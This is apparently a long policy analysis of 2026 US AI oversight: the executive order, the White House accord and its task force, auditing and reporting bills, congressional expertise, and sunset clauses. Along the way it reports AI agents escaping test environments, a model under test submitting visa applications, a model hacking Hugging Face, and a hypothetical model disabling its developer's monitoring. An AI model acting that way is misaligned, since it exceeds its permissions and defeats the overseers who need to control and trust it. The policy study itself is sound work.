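The order also bars using this procedure to create a mandatory licence. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier text, and told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That version allowed for a 90-day review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the shorter period in the signed order a victory for the industry.

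Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, though probably not to investigate a surprising result and fix what caused it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer should have come forward and did not. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out that the programme also overlaps with testing the Commerce Department already ran. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the blogger Goryachev writes that officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The public could not yet see the framework, which sets the terms of those companies' oversight.

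A less noticed part of the order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Companies are likely to be more forthcoming there because the flaws they report are in other people's software, so they don't have to admit any fault of their own.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

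On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, they agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
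- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

All four layers inform the company's own board, and none requires a report to the government, so officials gain little from the accord directly. It also creates no legal duties, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among the six companies. The accord may still make companies safer, since a director who has read an auditor's warning can't later claim ignorance.

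Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, finds no announced means of enforcing it and quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calling it a start. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them. This gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

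Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the Super Intelligence Force, which was given the job of following up, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its first action was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the account of the incident to a State Department spokesman.

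The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so companies have to guess how quickly they must report.

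On 3 December the task force and the six signatories set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract.

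### Bills that would turn requests into duties

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have made several of these channels compulsory. Developers would have had to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours for the most urgent, and undergo an audit twice a year. Both deadlines match California's, so companies would not have had to follow a second timetable.

A 24-hour report is bound to be incomplete, because engineers rarely know within a day why a model did something. It is meant to let officials warn other possible victims, and the explanation can come later. Congress took this approach in 2022 for hacks on critical infrastructure, requiring a first report within 72 hours and updates as the facts emerge. But a reporting duty can take years to come into force. The 2022 law left the details to an agency rule, which was still not final four years later.

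Some legislators have preferred a softer approach. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 House bill that lapsed at the end of that Congress, would have had NIST add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and study voluntary incident reports. A voluntary system suits flaws that researchers are proud to find, but it is much less likely to uncover failures that embarrass a company, and those are the failures officials are least able to find on their own.

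The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, by placing government evaluators inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done something similar, basing its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They can enter the control room unannounced and read the maintenance records. They may not own shares in the operator, and they move to another site after at most seven years.

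An evaluator at an AI company would need to read internal test results, training plans and records of what AI agents did on the company's computers. An evaluator who saw only prepared presentations would add little to a written report. Evaluators would also need to be as well trained as the engineers whose work they examine, which is harder to achieve in AI than in a power plant whose design hasn't changed for decades.

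### Registering models

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, thinks governments have focused too much on the content of AI rules and too little on the machinery for making and applying them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she proposes a registration scheme for frontier models as part of that machinery, an idea she outlined in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially give the government basic facts about each model, such as its size, how they trained it and its known capabilities. Only registered models could legally be on the market.

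Unlike licensing, registration does not require the developer to prove that the model is safe. Like registering a car or a company, it tells the state that the model exists and who is responsible for it. In the Fable 5 episode, the administration used export controls partly because it had no ordinary legal means of withdrawing a model. A register would provide one, because officials could suspend a model's entry, but a fair scheme would have to limit the grounds for suspension.

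The European Union's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the law's test for systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model may in time fall below the threshold. A register of models also contains only what developers report. Still, a government can hardly decide which models to test if it does not know which ones exist, and filling in a short form takes a company almost no effort.

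### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's better-known idea appears in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which she wrote with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper argues that legislatures and agencies lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. It proposes separating the choice of goals from the choice of methods.

The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators would develop their own rules, tests and monitoring tools, and apply for a licence by showing that these can achieve the outcome. Every company in the regulated industry would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences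 of any that missed the target.

The scheme is attractive because officials can judge results without keeping up with every technique. A private regulator can also pay market salaries and replace an outdated test in a week, which helps with both the knowledge deficit and the pacing problem. But the scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, as it can by counting car accidents. It can't usefully count catastrophes caused by frontier AI, because even one would be too many and there have been none to compare, so an incompetent private regulator might have a perfect record for years.

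The bills before Congress keep the licensed private bodies from Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets proposal but drop much of the rest. The bills' independent verification organisations mainly audit developers, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also write the rules. An audit gives officials something to act on before a disaster, which solves part of the measurement problem. But the government then needs some of the expertise that regulatory markets were supposed to make unnecessary. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, so it probably leaves auditors more freedom in what they measure developers against.

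The conflict of interest that Bullock expects in Illinois, where developers will pay their own auditors, could remain after the adaptation. In Europe, medical device manufacturers also pay the private "notified bodies" that certify them. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP usually knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants before French officials stopped sales in 2010.

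Frontier AI would make this worse because there are so few developers that an auditor that offends one could lose a fifth of its market. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep private regulators honest. The government could address the problem more directly by assigning an auditor to each company, paying it from a levy on the industry, and rotating the assignments. But auditors would then no longer compete for clients, which would remove some of the pressure to innovate that made private regulation attractive.

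### Whether companies know, and whether they report

Each of these channels rests on the assumption that companies hold information that would change an official's judgement. A review published in October 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is some of the best evidence that they do. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. When METR examined the claim, it also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

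A reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards, even though Anthropic had published more than the law required and had let outsiders read more than it published. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as models improve.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This limits what any reporting duty can do, because even an honest company can't report a problem that its own tests miss. Only an outsider with different tests has much chance of finding such a problem, so METR's work supports the channels that let outsiders investigate for themselves.

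Whether companies will report truthfully is harder to judge, because successful lies go undetected. Duball relays a New York Times account, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before one of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Executives had asked for faster testing. The account shows that information can fail to reach a company's leaders, not that OpenAI lied to anyone. A report those leaders sign may be sincere but wrong. SB 53 therefore protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

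Developers also made some candid disclosures that year, including Anthropic's four cases. But in all of these, the models had entered somebody else's systems, and the victims had their own records. A company gains little by hiding an incident that outsiders may soon expose. If a model disabled the monitoring on its developer's internal network, no outsider would have such records, and officials would have to rely on inspection, auditors or a whistleblower.

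Laws that punish false statements help a little. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Investors provide another check, because securities law lets shareholders sue over a misleading prospectus, and the sums at stake could far exceed a $1 million fine. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation, which Duball also describes, warns of harm from the autonomous abilities of its models.

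### Whether government can protect and use what it learns

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

The information had already been useful by then. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. The Jerusalem Post reported that at the meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The private warning gave defenders a head start of at least a few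 days, which they would not have had with an early public announcement because it would have alerted attackers at the same time.

The case was easy in one respect, because both sides wanted to talk. The companies had made a remarkable discovery, and the government's own networks were at risk. The case is a weaker guide to what a company would do with evidence that its flagship product was unsafe. Outside cryptographers cannot yet check the official reassurance, because nobody will tell them which algorithms are weak.

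An intelligence agency has mixed motives about disclosing a weakness of this kind, because it can exploit the weakness while it stays secret. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. Hackers published the agency's tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. By June, others had used the tool in two attacks: WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which disrupted global shipping. The episode shows that even a capable agency can lose its secrets. It also suggests that the body that receives developers' reports should have defence as its main job.

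Civilian agencies lose information as well. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers took anything, but had to warn the plants that they might have done so. A file of every frontier developer's unsolved security problems would be a more tempting target. The most practical protection is to collect less. Government evaluators can test a model on the company's computers and take away only their findings, so the weights are never stored on a federal server. Reports can describe a dangerous capability without explaining how to reproduce it.

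Close contact brings the risk of capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about why they had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that examiners who worked alongside the big banks had become deferential, partly because they depended on the banks' goodwill for information. Rotating examiners helps, as the nuclear inspectors' seven-year limit suggests. A legal right to records also helps, because examiners who can demand documents depend less on goodwill. Current federal arrangements for AI include no such right. Officials who annoy a developer can lose access to its models, which would make most people more deferential.

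### Objections from companies and their critics

Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, since a training method may be worth more than the computers that run it. Governments have long handled similar secrets. The Food and Drug Administration receives the manufacturing details of every new medicine, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The larger danger may be that companies label too much as secret. In METR's case, the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public changed a reviewer's mind.

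A report can also become evidence against the company that files it. American companies cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs to individuals, but their lawyers will still advise them to write as little as possible. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. To encourage pilots to report their mistakes, NASA removes names from the accounts they send it, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report within ten days.

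Congress already gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which it passed with an expiry date, shields firms from lawsuits over sharing data on hacking threats. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure keeps the incident report out of court, but victims can still prove the same facts by other means. The 2022 law seems the better model for AI, because full immunity would deny victims compensation in order to get the government information.

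Another complaint is that the present system depends on private bargaining. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) refers readers to Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the June order, titled "AI Governance by Phone Call". When a company's treatment depends on its standing with the White House, officials can use each disclosure against it, and they may treat a favoured rival more gently for the same finding. The order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue if a 30-day review stretched to 60.

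Informality has advantages. Officials obtained dated commitments within ten weeks of the accord, which is faster than Congress usually acts, and a phone call was probably a good way to deliver the news about cryptography. Informality works less well when the government wants to refuse something. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would slow a refusal by days but make it far easier to defend.

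Reporting duties can favour large firms, which spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. California's $500 million threshold spares small developers most of the burden, but it also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model. Desai wants requirements to match the risk, so that smaller firms can afford to take part. There is at least as much reason to suspect the voluntary system of favouring large firms, because the accord's six signatories are to meet regularly, without their smaller competitors, to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

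## Independent expertise for legislators

Developers give their reports and models to agencies rather than to the legislators who write the statutes. In the United States, these agencies answer to the president, who can keep their findings from Congress. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, legislators lost access to them along with the public.

Secrecy rules further limit the expert help legislators can get. Members of Congress can see classified material without a background check, but their aides need a security clearance, and most don't have one. A member may come back from a classified briefing on hacking tests and have nobody in the office to discuss it with.

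Committees also split responsibility for AI. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, Homeland Security deals with attacks on infrastructure, and Energy and Commerce handles most consumer technology. A briefing for one committee does not automatically reach the others. A House member may employ only 18 permanent staff, some of whom spend their days on constituents' problems. The aide who covers AI probably covers several other subjects and may leave within two or three years for a better-paid job.

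State legislatures usually have even less help. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in June 2026, counts 1,346 AI bills introduced in 48 states that year. Many state legislators work part time and have no policy staff of their own. Extra experts in Washington would not advise them.

### Receiving information and judging it

A legislator can receive accurate information and still draw the wrong conclusion. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) gives an example from the Fable 5 episode. Anonymous officials suggested that the government had acted because Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, but the same vulnerability existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. A legislator who heard only about Amazon's finding would have thought the danger was new. A good adviser would have asked whether older models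 had the same flaw.

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. One was Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, whose office replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know the law should regulate it. Members can reasonably vote on AI without using it, as they vote on nuclear power without having run a reactor, but their advisers need direct experience, which Senate rules limit. Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over regulation, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026).

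Congressional staff have complained about a lack of expertise for years. In a Congressional Management Foundation survey published in 2017, 81% of senior aides said access to nonpartisan policy expertise within Congress was very important, and 24% were very satisfied with their access. The survey predates the current AI boom, but the problem seems to persist. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

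### Hearings, subpoenas and fellows

Congress can question companies directly. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify after Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the company's tools for espionage. Witnesses can decline such a request unless they are subpoenaed, and the majority party controls subpoenas. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 51 House Democrats called for hearings and wrote to the two companies about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. As members of the minority they could not compel an answer, though their party will be able to from January 2027.

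If a company defies a subpoena, the House can hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit can take years. Even when the company complies, the House still needs someone who can understand the documents.

Fellowships can give legislators technical expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Outside organisations pay for the fellows, so Congress gets their work almost free, but this funding is also the main objection to the fellowships. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. It also reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

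A funder's influence is more likely to come through the choice of fellows, and through the fellows' hopes of a job afterwards, than through instructions, which funders do not normally give. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good overall, but asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

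### The research services Congress already has

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from any member of Congress in confidence and publishes reports. It can explain a bill or summarise the research on a subject within days, but it does not test AI models. The library has requested $5.4 million for an AI platform that would help CRS analyse legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

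The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes. It has also assessed technologies since 2002, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed in 1995.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

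Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Congressional committees had been relying on executive-branch scientists to judge programmes that those scientists wanted to run. Representative Charles Mosher, one of the office's founders, said Congress was "outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies (Federation of American Scientists, *I Want My OTA*, 2026).

The OTA answered to a board of twelve members of Congress. Each chamber supplied half of them, and the two parties had equal numbers. Committee leaders requested studies, and the board approved them. The staff then brought together outside experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another, and wrote a report that set out options without recommending one. By 1995 the OTA had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It produced about 750 publications.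 A 1983 OTA study found little evidence that lie detectors could screen employees reliably, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose.

The OTA was not trusted at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that board members had their own aides working inside the office, and that its first director and the board's Republican vice chair had both resigned by 1977. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing the expert panels. In 1984 the OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence, a freedom CAISI did not have in 2026.

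Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and defunded the OTA the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists critics' complaints that the office's reports took too long, cost too much and sometimes showed bias, and that other bodies could do the same work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the office lost its funding because too few members used it. These explanations are compatible. The office mainly served committee chairs, and in the House they had all been Democrats for forty years, so the new majority had little reason to defend it.

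### Attempts to revive it

Congress never repealed the OTA's statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. A bill to redesign the office died in committee in 2022, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022). In 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported.

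The latest bill, introduced on 29 October 2026, would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte is the only Republican among the five sponsors named in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding.

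The two-week limit addresses the complaint about speed, which matters more for AI than it did for acid rain. But an office that gave only quick answers would largely duplicate CRS, and duplication was one of the arguments for closing the OTA. Engineers on loan would know about current models, though those from industry would return to employers whose regulation they had just advised on.

Money is a more basic obstacle. The OTA's last budget was about $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025 on all issues, including AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) notes that six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of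 Congress.

Congress could also build on its existing agencies. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and adding a small office of science advisers. Takano (2024), the Democrat who leads the revival effort, told appropriators that Congress had strengthened the two agencies but had not added the office. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal commission, published a draft bill for the office, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026).

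Britain has a smaller version of the OTA, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which Members of Parliament and peers founded with donations in 1989 and Parliament has funded since 1993. POST writes briefings of a few pages, has outside experts review them, and publishes them. Doctoral students write many of the briefings during short fellowships, funded mostly by research councils and learned societies. POST has avoided two of the OTA's weaknesses because it is cheap and backbench MPs can use its work as easily as committee chairs can. But civil servants draft most British bills, so MPs need less technical help than members of Congress do.

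| Body | Size | What it provides | Main limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | 543 employees in 2019 | Quick answers for any member, and public reports | Summarises what others know |
| GAO's technology team | More than 100 | Detailed assessments | Often takes many months |
| OTA | About 200 in 1995 | Detailed studies of policy options for committees | Slow, and few members used it |
| POST | A small staff and visiting doctoral students | Short public briefings | Little access to secret or company information |
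| Proposed Congressional Office of Technology | Not specified | Answers within two weeks, and reports on new technology | No funding |

None of these bodies has a right to examine a developer's unreleased models, and the new bill's sponsors do not promise one. Legislators therefore still depend on the companies for information about the newest capabilities.

### Regular briefings by frontier developers

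OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in April 2026 on models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic briefed the committee's members on Mythos in May. Both leaders of the subcommittee that planned a hearing on Mythos missed that session, CyberScoop reported.

Bailey wants government agencies to have "structured, ongoing" access to models before release, and a similar argument supports regular briefings for legislators. When briefings are occasional, a company can time them to a product launch or a bill it wants to influence. If every frontier developer had to answer the same questions each quarter, a committee could compare each company's answers with its rivals' and with its own from the previous quarter, and could notice when a company stopped mentioning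 a problem.

The objection to company briefings is that the company also defines the problem. At a closed demonstration, Anthropic had Mythos look for a weakness in a banking system and use it to take money out of accounts. The model did so, then repaired the weakness. *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (The News International, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino: "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary." The demonstration may have been accurate, but it presented AI as a hacking threat that the same AI could solve. Someone who watched it would learn little about, say, whether the company could control its own agents.

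The same influence can reach the text of a law. The Federation of American Scientists describes lobbyists for AI companies circulating draft bills in Congress. One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator without an adviser might argue about the numbers and not notice the word "imminent", which could rule out action against a danger that develops slowly.

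The most useful way for committees to reduce this influence is probably to pair each company with an outside expert who has studied the model beforehand. Without that preparation, members may just hear two confident people contradict each other. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that one specialist considered Anthropic's warnings about its own AI "pure hype". Garbarino could not settle that disagreement by watching another demonstration chosen by the company, but an expert could propose a test that would settle it.

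Publishing logs of legislators' contacts would cost very little. US lobbyists report their spending and subjects every quarter, but not which members they met. Members of the European Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. A log would show if a committee had met five developers and no independent researchers, though not what anyone said. It would need an exception for whistleblowers.

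Giving cleared staff secure access would let members discuss a secret briefing with someone who understood it. It would weaken the company's control over what members are told only if the staff could choose their own tests. Paying advisers with public money removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Foundation money is only a partial substitute, because foundations also have opinions about AI policy, and some of their donors own shares in developers.

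### A dangerous capability disclosed in confidence

Suppose a developer tells a House committee, in confidence, that its unreleased model can take over the software that runs many cities' water treatment plants. What members may disclose depends partly on the kind of meeting. If it was a formal closed hearing, House rules let the committee release the testimony only by a committee vote. Informal briefings have no equivalent rule. If the information from a briefing is also unclassified, the main restraints on members are their promises and their fear that the company will tell them less next time.

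The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debates and hearings, even about classified information. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later upheld his immunity. The protection does not cover press releases or interviews, and either chamber can still punish its own members. A member who sold shares because of the briefing could also be breaking insider trading law.

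A legally protected disclosure can still be inaccurate. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later reported a more limited account from an unnamed official, who said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so few legislators are better placed to get such a claim right.

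In the water plant case, the committee should therefore ask whether the model had only found a flaw in a plant's software or had taken control of it, and whether models already on sale could do the same. It could ask CAISI, but the administration might not let CAISI answer. GAO could investigate, but probably not before the release, and the developer could refuse it access to the model. The quickest reliable check would be for a cleared adviser to watch the model attack a copy of the real control software, under conditions the adviser had set.

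If the committee confirms the claim, it can alert the Department of Homeland Security, press the developer to wait, or issue a subpoena. It cannot order the developer to withhold the model, because that would require a new statute or an executive official with the necessary power. The developer can therefore release the model and later say, truthfully, that it told Congress. To guard against this, the committee could keep a dated record of what it heard and asked, and agree at the start on when confidentiality will end, such as when the plants have installed a fix.

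## Laws that expire unless renewed

Even well-advised legislators will pass some AI laws that turn out to be mistaken, and others that suit one year's models but not the next year's. A sunset clause shifts the burden of finding votes from those who want to repeal a law to those who want to keep it past its expiry date.

The argument over sunset clauses is about as old as the US Constitution. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, his estimate of how long one generation stays in the majority. Most modern objections are versions of those Madison gave in reply: property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end, and each deadline would start a fight over what should come next.

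Jacob Gersen, a law professor, made a detailed modern case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A temporary law is easier to pass than a permanent one but harder to keep, because opponents concede less at the start and supporters have to win again later. Its main benefit is that legislators have seen the law at work by the time they vote on it again. Gersen thought this especially useful for newly recognised risks, which legislators can easily misjudge soon after a shock. Congress was in this position when it suddenly took an interest in AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

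A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas repeal requires the legislature to pass another law. A review clause requires somebody to report on how a law is working, but the law stays in force whatever the report concludes. A pilot applies a rule to a limited group or area to find out whether it works. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) treats experimental laws as a separate category because they depart from the ordinary rules for some people to produce evidence. A sunset clause usually applies to everyone the law covers, and the law can expire without anyone having learned anything from it.

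### Choices in the drafting

A sunset clause can be a single sentence. Magaziner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–29*, proposed that the requirements of a House bill expire five years after enactment, without specifying who would review them or how. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, calls this simplest form an unqualified sunset and thinks it suits emergencies, when legislators grant unusual powers for a temporary crisis. AI is not temporary, so a sunset clause in an AI law needs more thought.

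Drafters first have to decide whether the expiry date applies to one duty, an agency, the preemption of state law, or the whole act. If an agency expires but the duties it enforces do not, companies have obligations that nobody checks. If federal duties expire but preemption continues, neither Washington nor the states can regulate the matter. An expiry date on funding has much less effect. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised money for CAISI for three years, but Congress routinely funds programmes after their authorisations run out, spending more than $500 billion a year on them.

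The period before a law expires has to be long enough to produce evidence of how the law works, even though frontier developers replace their models every few months, which seems to favour short periods. Regulators need time to hire staff, companies to comply, and courts to settle disputes. If the law expires before any of this has happened, reviewers will have little to examine.

Frazier adds that drafters must decide what criteria the review will use, what vote renewal will require, and whether renewal makes the law permanent or starts another period. He warns that vague criteria leave companies unsure whether a law will last. He also describes how legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, only for the review to omit critical information and the law to become permanent. To prevent this, he wants university researchers to help set objective criteria in advance and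 independently assess the law against them.

In the US Senate, 41 senators can usually block a bill. They can therefore end a temporary law by blocking its renewal, although they can also protect a permanent law from repeal. Congress can keep a minority from blocking renewal by guaranteeing a vote within a set time, as it did for the yearly renewal of import sanctions on Burma after 2003. Without such a procedure, a sunset clause gives a minority more power over the law than it had when the law passed.

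### A worked example over nine years

Suppose a legislature is considering an AI rule whose effects are uncertain. There is a 60% chance that the rule is good and yields a benefit of 10 a year, and a 40% chance that it is bad and yields a loss of 10 a year. Over nine years a good rule is worth 90 and a bad one −90. If the legislature keeps the rule throughout, its expected value is:

0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90 = 18

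Now suppose the rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it for the other six. The first three years have an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6. Let q be the chance that the legislature renews the rule if it is good, and s the chance that it renews the rule if it is bad. Six more years of a good rule are worth 60, which contributes 0.6 × 60 × q, or 36q. Six more years of a bad rule cost 60, which takes away 0.4 × 60 × s, or 24s. The total is therefore:

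6 + 36q − 24s

| What happens at year three | q | s | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature never renews | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| It tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| It always renews | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| It reviews the rule fairly well | 0.9 | 0.3 | 31.2 |
| It reviews the rule perfectly | 1 | 0 | 42 |

If the review doesn't help the legislature distinguish good rules from bad ones, q equals s and the formula becomes 6 + 12q. This never exceeds 18, so adding an expiry date never improves the result and usually worsens it. The gain to 31.2 comes entirely from the review, which leads the legislature to drop most bad rules and keep most good ones.

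A legislature could get the same gain from a permanent rule if it carried out the same review at year three and repealed the bad rules. The difference appears when the legislature fails to decide. A temporary rule then ends and is worth nothing more, while a permanent one continues and is worth 12 on average over the last six years (36 − 24). Let r be the chance that the legislature reaches a decision, and suppose that its decisions are as good as in the fourth row of the table. A decision is then worth 36 × 0.9 − 24 × 0.3 = 25.2 over those six years. The two values are:

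- with a sunset clause: 6 + 25.2r
- without one: 6 + 25.2r + 12(1 − r), or 18 + 13.2r

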